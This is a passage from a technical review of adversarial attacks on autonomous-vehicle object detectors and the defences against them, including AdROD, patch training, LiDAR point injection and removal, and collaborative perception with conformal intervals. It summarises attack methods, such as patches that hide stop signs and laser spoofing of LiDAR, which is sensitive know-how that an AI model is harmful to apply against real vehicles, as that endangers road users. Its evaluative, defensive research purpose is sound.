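AdROD has two modes. AdROD-I, which runs continuously, tries to recover the lost accuracy by separating objects hidden by a patch from false alarms. Lowering the confidence threshold would bring back both, since both tend to have low confidence. The generated detectors' scores can help distinguish them, because a patch usually fools only some of the detectors, while a false alarm tends to get a similar score from all of them.

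Suppose four detectors give objectness scores of 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7 to a patched stop sign, and 0.40, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.45 to a shadow. Both sets average 0.45, but the variance is 0.0925 for the sign and 0.00125 for the shadow.

For each frame, AdROD-I ranks the locations by this variance. It keeps detections with a confidence of at least 0.5, and keeps those between 0.3 and 0.5 only if they are among the ten with the highest variance. It then merges the result with the original detector's output on the unshuffled image. This brought mAP on clean images back up to 54.1% without making the stop-sign patch more successful.

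### AdROD-II: waiting for an object to vanish

AdROD-II runs only the original detector until something suspicious happens. A Kalman filter tracks each object by estimating its position, size and motion and predicting where it should appear next. An object that drives away shrinks before it disappears, whereas a patched sign can vanish at full size while the vehicle is still approaching it.

*AdROD* includes a frame-by-frame example from an outdoor test:

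1. Up to frame 125, the original detector finds the stop sign and the tracker follows it.
2. In frame 126, the patch takes effect and the sign disappears from the detector's output. AdROD-II adds the sign to a watch list and continues to predict its position.
3. In frame 127, the sign is still missing.
4. In frame 128, the detector misses it for the third time in a row. AdROD-II now runs generated detectors one after another, keeps only detections that match the predicted position, and stops as soon as one of them recovers the sign.

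The delay avoids unnecessary work. When AdROD-II waited only one frame, the attack success rate fell from 5.8% to 3.3%, but nearly every momentary miss by the original detector started the extra detectors. When it waited five frames, the rate rose to 7.9%.

AdROD-II reacts when the system loses a sign it was tracking, so it cannot react if the patch hides the sign from the detector as soon as the sign comes into view. The AdROD paper suggests running the extra detectors periodically as a fallback.

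### How much random choice helps

Suppose a patch hides a stop sign from half of the detectors that AdROD can generate. If the vehicle always used the same detector, an attacker who knew which one could hide the sign in every frame. If it uses a new random detector in each of five frames, and the failures are independent, the chance that the sign stays hidden throughout is

$$0.5^5 \approx 0.031$$

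Now suppose the detectors share a weakness. In 20% of encounters, the light and viewing angle allow the patch to exploit it, and the patch fools every detector. In the other 80%, the patch fools 37.5% of them. The average is still 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5, but the chance that the sign stays hidden for five frames is

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.375^5 \approx 0.206$$

This is more than six times as high, and it would stay above 20% no matter how many frames the vehicle had. Running several detectors on the same frame has the same limit.

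The generated detectors probably share weaknesses, because they are all corrections to the same trained weights. The tests with Faster R-CNN also suggest this. AdROD-I reduced the attack success rate from 63.5% to 9.0% with two generated detectors, but the rate was 9.8% with three and 9.0% with four. If the detectors failed independently and an attack succeeded only when all of them failed, four detectors would have reduced the rate to about 0.8%. AdROD-I's rules for merging detections may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

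### Outdoor and digital tests

The main outdoor test used SysAdv, an attack that designs a patch to work across the range of sizes at which an approaching camera sees the sign. The AdROD team attached the printed patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. The patch had no effect on the undefended detector beyond 12 metres. It hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, in all frames between 8 and 4 metres, and in 46% of frames within 4 metres. The average attack success rate was 2.5% with AdROD-I and 5.8% with AdROD-II.

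The defence did less well in a third-party security challenge, which used a different camera on a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h. One version of the patch succeeded in 75.9% of frames without a defence, 31.0% with AdROD-I and 34.5% with AdROD-II. A version prepared at lower resolution succeeded in 71.9%, 21.9% and 34.4% respectively. These results are probably a better guide to how AdROD would perform outside its developers' set-up.

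The digital tests covered more kinds of object and patch. The team compared AdROD-I with methods that clean the image before detection. LGS smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, SAC uses a separate network to find and remove patches, and Jedi looks for areas with unusually high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixels are. ObjectSeeker works differently, by running the detector on many partly masked copies of the image. The figures are attack success rates in percent, so lower is better:

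| Target and patch | Undefended | LGS | SAC | Jedi | ObjectSeeker | Trained on stop-sign patches | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8 | 52.1 | 72.8 | 65.5 | 65.1 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| Stop sign, smooth SysAdv | 37.5 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 48.3 | 28.7 | 9.3 | 15.3 |
| Person, rectangular | 68.5 | 56.3 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 52.4 | 67.6 | 17.2 |
| Person, square | 58.7 | 29.8 | 12.4 | 33.2 | 33.6 | 64.6 | 8.8 |
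| Traffic light, wide | 72.9 | 35.1 | 13.1 | 54.7 | 51.2 | 48.3 | 20.2 |
| Car, fixed position | 91.3 | 64.8 | 64.4 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 61.4 | 24.7 |
| Car, free position | 86.8 | 66.7 | 53.4 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 50.4 | 28.8 |

AdROD-I was the only defence that helped substantially in every row, though it was not always the best. SAC did better on traffic lights but made no difference on stop signs, probably because it was built for square patches with a noisy texture. Against the smooth patch, LGS and Jedi were worse than using no defence. With AdROD-I, patches on cars still succeeded in about a quarter of images.

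The attacker in these tests designed the patches against the undefended detector, and cleaning methods can do worse when the attacker plans for them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on the detection of people and found that adaptive attacks easily got past SAC, and that an attacker could bypass LGS by making the patch smoother. PAD was relatively robust, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to its complex segmentation model, whose gradients are hard to use in an attack. That is weak evidence that PAD will stay robust, because FGAA also looked strong until someone found a gradient that worked. PAD is also far too slow for a moving vehicle, as the KDAT tests showed.

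### Why the training class and patch type matter

The AdROD team trained two other detectors on attacked images, one with patches on stop signs and the other with patches on people. In the outdoor test with the stop sign, the detector trained on stop-sign patches did about as well as AdROD, while the one trained on patches on people did much worse.

In the digital tests, training on stop-sign patches gave almost no protection to people. It lowered the rectangular patch's success rate by less than one percentage point and raised the square patch's by about six.

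A likely reason is that training adjusts the weights for the objects it covers. When the detector misses a patched stop sign, the update strengthens its response to the remaining red edge and the visible letters. The features that identify a person, and the patterns that suppress them, are different. Stop-sign training still gave some protection to other objects, lowering the attack success rate on cars and traffic lights by 20 to 37 points.

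The type of patch also matters. In another test, a semi-transparent pattern covered the whole stop sign. At opacities up to 30%, AdROD did better than the detector trained on solid stop-sign patches, even though the latter had trained on the right class. The detector trained on people did noticeably worse than the one trained on stop signs. At higher opacities, the pattern distorted the sign so much that none of the defences worked well.

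These comparisons show the limits of training on one class and one type of patch. The team did not test a detector trained on patches for many classes, so the comparisons don't establish that AdROD is better than all patch training.

### Adaptive attacks on AdROD

An attacker who has a copy of AdROD's generator can produce sample detectors and design a patch that fools all of them. The AdROD team tested this attack, giving the attacker everything except the random numbers the vehicle uses while driving. Withholding those numbers is reasonable if the vehicle keeps them secret and nobody can predict them.

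The attack success rate on stop signs rose from 19.5% to 25.7% when the patch was made with two sample detectors, but fell to 15.3% with ten. *AdROD* presents this as evidence that a larger and more varied group of detectors is harder to fool. But an attacker with access to the generator could still use the original patch, which succeeded 19.5% of the time, so the lower figure means that the search for a better patch failed. The patch made with ten samples was also a weak attack in general, succeeding in only 22.2% of images on the undefended detector, compared with 72.8% for the original. More optimisation steps or a different starting point might produce a stronger one.

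The team also tried to defeat AdROD-I's use of disagreement by adding a term to the attack that makes the sample detectors' objectness scores more alike. This lowered the attack's success rate at every setting. The two aims may conflict, as the team suggests, but this attack used the same optimisation procedure. The adaptive attacks did not target AdROD-II's trigger, for example with a patch meant to hide the sign from the moment it comes into view.

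AdROD deals only with attacks on real objects. It is not designed to remove objects that an attacker has invented, and AdROD-I might even preserve such an object if the detectors disagree about it.

### Running time and switching to a slower detector

On a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small NVIDIA computer, the undefended YOLO-small processed 66.9 frames per second, while AdROD-I processed 5.4. That leaves nearly a fifth of a second between frames, so AdROD-I is probably too slow to run continuously on this hardware in traffic.

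AdROD-II takes 3% longer than the original detector when nothing has triggered it. Under attack in the outdoor test, it averaged 13.9 frames per second, or about 72 ms per frame, which is within the team's 100 ms limit. It needed about three generated detectors per frame on average. If a frame needed all ten, the published timings imply about 196 ms, nearly twice the limit. A difficult attack could therefore slow the detector when fast detection matters most. An attacker might also cause this delay deliberately with a pattern that makes objects appear and vanish.

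*ARES* (2025) applies the same switching idea to certifiably robust detectors, which offer guarantees against patches but take a lot of computation. One such detector, ObjectSeeker, took almost 97 times as long as the undefended detector in the AdROD tests. ARES normally runs in a fast mode with low security. When it detects an attack, it switches to the slow, robust detector and reschedules the vehicle's other computing tasks so they still meet their deadlines.

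ARES increased the frame rate by up to 8.9 times over its baseline. In tests with randomly generated sets of tasks, it also improved schedulability, the ability to finish all tasks by their deadlines, by 40.8% to 62.9%. Neither result measures robustness. The slow detector's guarantee applies only after ARES switches to it, so if ARES fails to detect an attack, it stays in the unprotected fast mode.

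### Training on a wider range of patches

Patch training such as KDAT, which helped against printed patches in a shop, adds no running time. However, it is difficult to produce training patches varied enough for it to work against patches the detector has never seen. Ordinary methods optimise one patch over a large set of images, which is slow and tends to produce similar patches.

*IPG* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025) speeds this up with incremental patch generation. The method optimises a patch on a small random sample of about 550 images, saves it, then continues from there with a new sample. It produced 25 patches in 112.6 hours, while the usual method took 49.4 hours for one. The new patches had a slightly lower average success rate against the undefended YOLOv5, at 60.0% compared with 66.9%.

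Lee and colleagues then trained the detector on clean images and images with 50 of these patches, in equal parts. Clean mAP barely changed, from 65.8% to 65.5%. They tested it on the patches used in training, on new patches made against the trained detector, and on patches of random noise. The success rate counts every object the detector misses, including those it would have missed anyway:

| Patches in the test | Before training | After training |
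|---|---|---|
| Patches used in training | 62.1% | 16.2% |
| New patches made against the trained detector | 62.1% | 58.8% |
| Random noise | 52.5% | 17.8% |

The detector learned to cope with random noise and the patches it had seen, but an attacker who made new patches lost only 3.3 points. Lee and colleagues describe this as a significant improvement in inherent robustness, which is hard to accept. In an earlier comparison, their t-SNE map showed that the features of patches made by IPG spread over a wider area than those of a patch made in the usual way. The result for new patches suggests that this variety did not cover the weaknesses those patches exploited.

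PBCAT had more success by combining different kinds of perturbation. It places a patch at a random position in about half of the object boxes, divides each patch into 64 squares and attacks the half of them with the largest gradients. It also adds a perturbation with a budget of 4 to the whole image. These are the AP scores for people with Faster R-CNN, in percent, under attacks designed against each trained detector:

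| Training | Patch | Clothing pattern (AdvTexture) | Camouflage clothing (AdvCaT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Whole-image perturbations | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on square patches alone did not help, even against a patch attack. Li and colleagues found that adding the whole-image perturbation made the largest difference against that attack, raising the score from 35.4% to 72.8%, while choosing squares by gradient mattered more for clothing. So whole-image training may not protect against patches by itself, but it can be a valuable part of training that does. PBCAT's gain was smaller on FCOS, where it scored 58.0% under the patch attack, 4.1 points above the standard detector. None of these tests used road scenes from a vehicle.

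*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is designed for cases with few labelled images. Its detector finds cars from above, and the attacker puts a printed patch on a car's roof. For training, ARMOR places patches of random noise on the cars instead of generating adversarial patches. It also paints everything outside the labelled boxes black, so that the detector has to rely on the cars themselves. The black background could teach the detector that anything not black is a car, so a last phase of training adds the original images back in.

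The main test used 780 training and 63 test images from one street camera. Wang and colleagues measured the detector's average confidence in the real cars, which needs to be above 0.5 for a detection:

| Training | No patch | Patch made for the original detector | Patch made against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| With random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
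| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

All three versions were also trained with artificial weather effects. As in IPG, training on random patches gave little protection against a patch made for the trained detector. Most of ARMOR's improvement came when training also removed the background.

ARMOR was more robust to a printed patch than ordinary fine-tuning, with a confidence of 0.75 compared with 0.38. The attack in the table started from the patch made for the original detector. Wang and colleagues found a stronger attack by starting from a random pattern, which reduced confidence from 0.62 to 0.48, just below the detection threshold. They changed one part of the attack at a time, so combining changes might reduce confidence further.

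It is unclear whether ARMOR would work from a moving vehicle. Cars on the road often hide one another, which they rarely do when seen from above, and a detector may need the background to recognise a distant or partly hidden pedestrian. ARMOR also had trouble with motion. In a test with moving toy cars and no patch, its confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 after ordinary fine-tuning.

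## LiDAR detectors and vehicles that share what they see

A LiDAR records each echo of its laser pulses as a point with three coordinates and a brightness, and together the points form a point cloud. An attacker can move, add or remove points in the cloud, whereas in an image an attacker can change the brightness of pixels but not their number.

### Moving, adding and removing points

An attack such as PGD can in principle adjust the coordinates of LiDAR points as it would pixel values. However, many LiDAR detectors first sort the points into voxels (small boxes) or pillars (vertical columns) and compute features for each cell. A point is either in a cell or not, so this step gives the attacker no useful gradient. It also means that a tiny movement can matter if it takes a point into another cell. If pillars are 24 cm wide, moving a point 2 cm across an edge changes the features of two pillars,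 while moving one 2 cm in the middle of a pillar changes very little.

On the road, an attacker can reach the detector only through its sensor. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) builds the physical limits of such attacks into a benchmark based on the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of recorded drives. An injected point has to lie along one of the sensor's beams. It hides the real surfaces behind it if it is the closest point on that beam, and the sensor never records it if it would lie behind everything else.

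Attack hardware has improved quickly. Zhang and colleagues cite an early demonstration that injected 140 points and a later device, PLA-LiDAR, that injects up to 4,200 and achieved false detection rates of 51% to 98% on two older detectors. Attackers can also remove points by firing rapid pulses at the sensor while it scans the target, which keeps the sensor from recording the true echoes. In the measurements that ATLAS uses, this removed 97% to 100% of the points in sectors up to 40° wide. At 20 metres, a 10° sector is about 3.5 metres wide, enough to cover the back of a car.

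Zhang and colleagues tested nine detectors and found that those with better scores on ordinary benchmarks tended to resist removal attacks better but injection attacks worse. They trace this weakness to a common training technique that pastes recorded objects into other scenes. A detector trained this way presumably learns to accept a car-shaped cluster of points wherever it appears, including one injected by an attacker.

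### Are recent LiDAR detectors more robust?

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink et al., 2026) compared two recent detectors with two older ones. PointPillars and its successor PillarNeSt use pillars, while CenterPoint and the newer FocalFormer3D use voxels.

Three of the five attacks add, remove or move points to lower a confidence score that combines the class probability with the predicted IoU:

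$$\text{confidence} = \sqrt{P_{\text{class}} \times \text{IoU}}$$

If a car has a class probability of 0.9 and a predicted IoU of 0.9, its confidence is 0.9. An attack that lowers the predicted IoU to 0.1 reduces the confidence to 0.3 without changing the class probability. The fourth attack suppresses the features that contribute most to detection and strengthens the rest. These four attacks are white-box, while the fifth, LiDAttack, is a black-box attack that searches for small movements of points.

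The table gives the relative fall in average precision on nuScenes, in percent. The first figure in each cell is for cars and the second is for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

| Detector | Adding points | Removing points | Moving points | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (older, pillars) | 85.4 / 36.5 | 25.9 / 17.7 | 10.0 / 23.9 | 8.6 / 26.1 |
| PillarNeSt (recent, pillars) | 32.2 / 54.8 | 24.6 / 41.1 | 20.2 / 38.9 | 8.0 / 19.4 |
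| CenterPoint (older, voxels) | 3.9 / 21.9 | 15.1 / 31.7 | 65.5 / 85.8 | 16.6 / 41.9 |
| FocalFormer3D (recent, voxels) | 7.8 / 31.8 | 20.6 / 34.8 | 38.9 / 81.5 | 17.5 / 30.1 |

Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that recent models are as vulnerable as their predecessors. Averaged over the four attacks, this is roughly right, but the results vary by class. For cars, the newer models lost less. PillarNeSt lost 21% and PointPillars 32%, while FocalFormer3D lost 21% and CenterPoint 25%. For pedestrians and riders, PillarNeSt lost more than PointPillars (39% compared with 26%), and the two voxel detectors, FocalFormer3D and CenterPoint, both lost about 45%.

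These falls are relative, so a recent detector may still find more objects under attack than an older one. Before the attack, FocalFormer3D had an mAP of 70.5% on nuScenes and PillarNeSt had 66.9%, compared with 58.0% for CenterPoint and 35.9% for PointPillars.

The type of cell seems to matter more than the detector's age. The voxel detectors were much more vulnerable to moved points, and the pillar detectors to added ones. The contrast was even clearer on Waymo, where moving points reduced average precision for cars by 91.0% with CenterPoint and 88.5% with FocalFormer3D, both voxel detectors, but by only 18.6% with PillarNeSt and 9.4% with PointPillars. Waymo's LiDAR has 64 beams and nuScenes' has 32, so a denser point cloud did not protect the voxel detectors. With only two detectors of each type, though, other design differences could explain part of the gap.

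Objects within 20 metres of the vehicle have more LiDAR points on them, but this did little to protect them when the attacker moved points or attacked features. For objects that the detectors still found on nuScenes, the attacks degraded the predicted orientation most.

LiDAttack lowered average precision by no more than about 2.6%. Chandorkar and colleagues infer from this that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks, but one attack is too little evidence for such a broad conclusion. Laser injection is also a black-box attack, and it has often fooled PointPillars. *LiDAR-SHIELD*, an October 2026 framework for testing both detection and segmentation (labeling individual points), also cites work in which adversarial examples transferred between LiDAR detectors of different designs.

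### Learned perturbations and small objects

Abraha, Graham-Knight and colleagues (2025), in *ConvNet-Generated Adversarial Perturbations for Evaluating 3D Object Detection Robustness*, trained a small network to produce the perturbations. The training loss rewards detection errors and penalises large changes, changes that shift all points in the same direction, and changes concentrated in one coordinate. Once trained, the network produces a perturbation in a single forward pass, which takes 1.2 to 2.0 ms, whereas PGD has to compute new gradients for each scene.

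Average precision fell by 8.28% for the SECOND detector on KITTI and by 23.90% for CenterPoint on nuScenes. The average change corresponded to between 0.5 and 2.6 cm at distances of 10 to 30 metres.

Abraha and colleagues describe pedestrians and cyclists in their highlights as three times as vulnerable as larger vehicles. This roughly fits nuScenes, where pedestrian detection fell by 31.69% and car detection by 8.88%. On KITTI, the falls were 13.16% for pedestrians, about 14% for cyclists and 0.16% for cars. The resulting ratio of more than 80 is not very informative because the fall for cars was so small, but detection fell more for pedestrians than for cars on both datasets. Pedestrians and cyclists have fewer points on them, so each disturbed point matters more. Size isn't the only factor, since the largest fall on nuScenes was 68.35% for barriers, which are long and thin.

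The method changes each voxel's features after the detector has sorted the points into voxels. An attacker with a laser can't do this directly, and the changed values may not correspond to any point cloud a LiDAR could record. The results show how sensitive the detectors are to small errors, but not how easily someone could cause those errors from the roadside.

### Curriculum-guided adversarial learning

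Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-Guided Adversarial Learning for Enhanced Robustness in 3D Object Detection*, present CGAL, a training method for a modified PointPillars. It orders KITTI scenes from easy to hard and introduces attacks gradually:

1. For 25 epochs, the detector trains on unattacked scenes.
2. For the next 50, it trains on both unattacked and attacked scenes, together with a new block of layers between the backbone and the detection head.
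3. For the last 25, it trains on attacked scenes only, and only the new block changes.

They also paste extra objects, mainly pedestrians and cyclists, into the scenes, because cars dominate KITTI.

The largest gain in the abstract, "at least 15 percentage points", is in accuracy without an attack and comes from the pasted objects. PointPillars rose from 69.1% to 85.7% in this setting. The pasting could make injection attacks more effective if the weakness that Zhang and colleagues found in other detectors applies here too.

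Other tests do use attacked scenes, so they measure more than accuracy on hard samples, but the attack is weak. It takes one FGSM step, and some of its gradients come from other networks. For background points, the gradient comes entirely from a separate segmentation model. These are the mAP figures in percent for three attack strengths on the paper's own scale:

| Version | Strength 1 | Strength 5 | Strength 10 |
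|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 62.1 | 27.9 | 14.9 |
| With the new block | 72.1 | 70.8 | 68.5 |
| With the block and adversarial training | 73.5 | 71.7 | 68.8 |
| With the block, pasted objects and ordering | 91.7 | 89.5 | 86.9 |
| With everything | 91.8 | 90.6 | 89.0 |

Adversarial training itself added between 0.2 and 2.1 points. Nearly all the resistance came from the new block, which raised mAP by more than 53 points at strength 10 before the detector had trained on any attacked scene. The block consists of radial basis functions, whose output depends on how close the input is to a stored centre $c$:

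$$\phi(x) = e^{-|x-c|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

When the input is 4σ from the centre, the output is only 0.0003 and the curve is almost flat, so the attacker learns little from the gradient about which way to go. The block may therefore have stopped the one-step attack without making the detector robust, as happened when PGD targeted only FGAA's final output.

An attack with many steps and random restarts would help settle this. Huang, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only attacks based on FGSM. They also describe the test data for one robustness comparison inconsistently, as the training split in the text but as the evaluation split in a figure caption.

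### Attacks through shared data

A lorry can hide a pedestrian from the car behind it, but another vehicle might detect the pedestrian. In collaborative detection, vehicles send each other raw point clouds or the features computed from them. A malicious vehicle can alter this data before sending it. This attack needs no laser, and the altered data doesn't have to follow the geometry of LiDAR beams.

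*Uncertainty Quantification for Collaborative Object Detection Under Adversarial Attacks* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence called TUQCP. Its first part is adversarial training on the messages that vehicles share. For each training scene, the method picks some vehicles at random and uses PGD to perturb their messages to increase the receiving vehicle's classification loss. The detector then trains on a mixture of perturbed and unperturbed messages. The random choice prevents it from simply learning to discount one particular sender.

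The second part estimates how far each box may be from the truth. An additional head outputs an uncertainty $\sigma$ for each coordinate, and training adds the loss

$$L_{\text{UQ}} = \frac{(y-\hat{y})^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma$$

where $y$ is the true coordinate and $\hat{y}$ the prediction. If the error is 1 metre, the loss is 1.31 for σ = 0.5, 0.50 for σ = 1 and 0.82 for σ = 2. It is lowest when σ equals the actual error, so the head has a reason to be neither overconfident nor too cautious. However, it can still become overconfident by fitting the training data too closely. Conformal prediction corrects for this with data kept out of training.

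### Computing a conformal threshold

Suppose nine calibration boxes have the following errors in metres, sorted by size:

$$0.1,\ 0.2,\ 0.3,\ 0.3,\ 0.4,\ 0.5,\ 0.6,\ 0.8,\ 1.2$$

Let the head give σ = 0.5 for all of them. Each box's score is its error divided by σ, so the scores are

$$0.2,\ 0.4,\ 0.6,\ 0.6,\ 0.8,\ 1.0,\ 1.2,\ 1.6,\ 2.4$$

To cover the truth at least 80% of the time with $n = 9$ scores, take the score at position

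$$\lceil (n+1) \times 0.8 \rceil = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$$

The eighth score is 1.6, so the threshold is $\hat{q} = 1.6$. Each new prediction gets the interval $\hat{y} \pm \hat{q}\sigma$. If the detector places a car 20 metres away with σ = 0.5, the interval is 20 ± 0.8 metres. If σ is 1.0, it is 20 ± 1.6 metres.

If the new box is the same kind of case as the nine calibration boxes, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The box therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of scoring among the lowest eight, where the interval covers it. This guarantee depends only on the calibration and new cases being alike, so it holds even if the head's estimates are inaccurate. The method changes the width of the intervals but doesn't correct the boxes.

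### What the 80.41% improvement means

The experiments used V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset of traffic at intersections, with 80 scenes for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing. Two of six participants sent perturbed data, and the attack was PGD with 25 steps. The "Upper-bound" detector combines raw point clouds from all vehicles, and the "Lower-bound" detector uses one vehicle's own data. The other four exchange features. These are average precision figures in percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

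| Detector | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, TUQCP | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 28.2 | 51.7 | 83% |
| DiscoNet | 25.3 | 47.7 | 89% |
| When2com | 17.6 | 29.5 | 68% |
| CoMamba | 29.3 | 52.5 | 79% |
| Upper-bound | 30.1 | 53.6 | 78% |
| Lower-bound | 22.5 | 31.5 | 40% |

The 80.41% gain in the abstract is relative to the same detectors under the same attack with no defence. It matches the average relative gain of the five collaborative detectors over IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. Including the single-vehicle detector would lower the average to about 74%.

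Without an attack, the defence lowered DiscoNet's score from 70.8% to 54.5%. Huang, Chen and colleagues don't report the single-vehicle detector's score without an attack, which would show how well a vehicle could do by ignoring every message. If that score were above 47.7%, a vehicle that suspected an attack would do better to ignore the others than to use DiscoNet with TUQCP.

Adding only the uncertainty head raised DiscoNet's score under attack from 25.3% to 40.9%, although this version had never trained on perturbed messages. *Uncertainty Quantification of Collaborative Detection for Self-Driving* (2022) reported a gain of at most 3.04% from its own uncertainty method on the same dataset without attacks. The much larger gain under attack may mean that PGD worked less well on the modified detector.

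Adversarial training then raised the score to 45.1%, and conformal prediction raised it to 47.7%. The second gain is odd because the threshold changes the width of the intervals and does not appear in the published training loss. It may be due to variation between training runs. Adversarial training was not tested without the uncertainty head, so the results don't show whether the head was needed.

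Changing the attack's target made little difference. An attack on box positions left DiscoNet with TUQCP at 54.1%, barely below its score on unaltered messages, so that attack was probably ineffective. At a larger perturbation budget, the corresponding detector scored 17.7% both with and without an attack, so the larger budget seems to have ruined its training. Huang, Chen and colleagues instead attribute the drop to an extremely strong attack.

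### How an attack breaks the coverage guarantee

The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases, and an attacker is trying to produce cases that don't. Suppose an attack triples every error in the nine-box example while σ stays at 0.5. The scores become

$$0.6,\ 1.2,\ 1.8,\ 1.8,\ 2.4,\ 3.0,\ 3.6,\ 4.8,\ 7.2$$

With the old threshold of 1.6, the intervals cover only two of the nine true positions. The nominal coverage would still be 80%, but the actual rate would be 22%. If the attack also caused the head to triple σ, the scores would not change and coverage would not drop. A white-box attacker would therefore try to increase the error while keeping σ small.

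TUQCP's published algorithm perturbs the training data but has no step that perturbs the validation data, which it uses to compute the threshold. Huang, Chen and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage but did not report how often the intervals contained the true positions, with or without an attack. They measured uncertainty with other scores, which can improve even when coverage is too low. Their attacks also did not try to keep σ small.

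Calibrating on attacked messages would help against the attack used for calibration, but it would widen the intervals. In the example, the eighth score after the attack is 4.8, so the interval grows from ±0.8 to ±2.4 metres. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) estimated the distance to the vehicle ahead from camera images and likewise needed wider intervals to keep the same coverage as the FGSM perturbation grew. Even with the new threshold, a different attack could still push coverage below the target.

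Even without an attack, the validation data provides less evidence than its size suggests, because its ten scenes contain about 1,000 frames but neighbouring frames from the same intersection are very similar. The intervals also apply only to boxes that the detector reports, so if an attack hides a pedestrian completely, that pedestrian gets no interval.

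## Does a more robust detector make the vehicle safer?

A more robust detector makes a vehicle safer only if it prevents the errors that lead to crashes, and mAP under attack does not distinguish those errors from harmless ones. The metric scores each image separately, but a vehicle also has a tracker, a planner and often other sensors, which may compensate for a brief error but not a lasting one.

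### How long an error lasts

Suppose a car travels at 50 mph (22.4 metres per second) towards a stationary car, and its detector processes 20 frames per second. It moves 1.1 metres between frames. At speed $v$ and deceleration $a$, its stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Gentle braking at 3.5 m/s² takes 71 metres, and emergency braking at 9.8 m/s² takes 25 metres.

If the detector misses the stationary car in three frames in a row, the vehicle travels 3.4 metres in that time. A tracker can fill that gap, as AdROD-II does for stop signs. If the detector misses the car in 60 frames in a row, the vehicle travels 67 metres, nearly the whole distance it needs to stop gently. mAP doesn't depend on the order of the images, so 60 misses in a row lower it by the same amount as 60 misses spread over an hour of driving.

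Now suppose the detector draws a perfect box around the car in every camera frame, but the system overestimates the car's distance by 10 metres. The planner starts braking gently when the estimate reaches 71 metres, but the true distance is 61. If nothing else intervenes, the vehicle hits the stationary car at $\sqrt{2 \times 3.5 \times 10} \approx 8.4$ m/s, or 19 mph.

Emergency braking could still prevent this crash if it used a separate sensor. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated such cases in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, using OpenPilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance while a human driver supervises. They inserted errors directly into OpenPilot's estimates of distance and road curvature, using values from earlier patch attacks. They compared no emergency braking, braking based on the attacked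 distance estimate, and braking based on an independent sensor, and concluded that the independent sensor was critical. Basic safety mechanisms and driver intervention sometimes prevented more accidents than a machine-learning defence. However, the simulated driver normally took 2.5 seconds to react, during which a car at 50 mph travels 56 metres, and attacks on steering remained hard to counter.

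A detector's accuracy can also collapse without much effect on driving. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, fed the output of two 3D detectors to a motion planner in 600 KITTI scenes. A faint perturbation of the whole image cut the average precision of one detector, DSGN, from 70.9% to almost zero on easy objects. The share of lane-keeping runs that were safe was 95.8% before the attack and 95.6% under its strongest version. A patch reduced the average precision of the other detector, Stereo R-CNN, only from 56.5% to 47.8%, but reduced the share of safe runs from 95.3% to 54.7%.

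The difference came from where the false objects appeared. The perturbation put most of them at the roadside, while the patch could put one in the vehicle's path. In most of the unsafe runs under the patch attack, the planner found no route, but collisions also rose from 1.1% to 4.7%. Under the faint perturbation, DSGN's collision rate rose from 1.7% to 5.9% when the vehicle moved into the right lane. These runs covered only about 15 metres at low speed, so they are weak evidence about motorway driving.

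### Distance errors in OpenPilot

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested defences on two tasks. OpenPilot's Supercombo network estimated the distance to the vehicle ahead from camera images, and YOLOv8 detected stop signs.

In the distance task, the attacks altered the area around the vehicle ahead in recorded driving videos. Random noise raised the average distance estimate by at most 0.3 metres. When the vehicle was within 20 metres, FGSM raised the estimate by 18.3 metres, and CAP-Attack, which updates a patch from frame to frame, raised it by 29.6 metres. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, raised it by 34.5 metres, so a vehicle 15 metres ahead would seem to be about 50 metres away. Errors were much smaller beyond 20 metres, probably because the attacked area fills less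 of the image.

They then tried several defences. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values, and randomisation resizes, pads or adds noise to the image. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, can also rebuild a cleaner version of the frame. Finally, they retrained the network on equal parts of all four attacks. The table gives the average error in metres, where a negative value means that the vehicle ahead seems too close:

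| Defence | Auto-PGD, 0–20 m | Auto-PGD, 60–80 m | CAP-Attack, 0–20 m | CAP-Attack, 60–80 m | Added time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 8.5 | 29.6 | 6.8 | None |
| Median blurring | 25.6 | 2.2 | 25.6 | 2.0 | About 20 ms |
| Bit-depth reduction | 28.9 | 0.9 | 28.2 | 0.6 | About 20 ms |
| Randomisation | 5.0 | −21.3 | 4.7 | −21.4 | About 20 ms |
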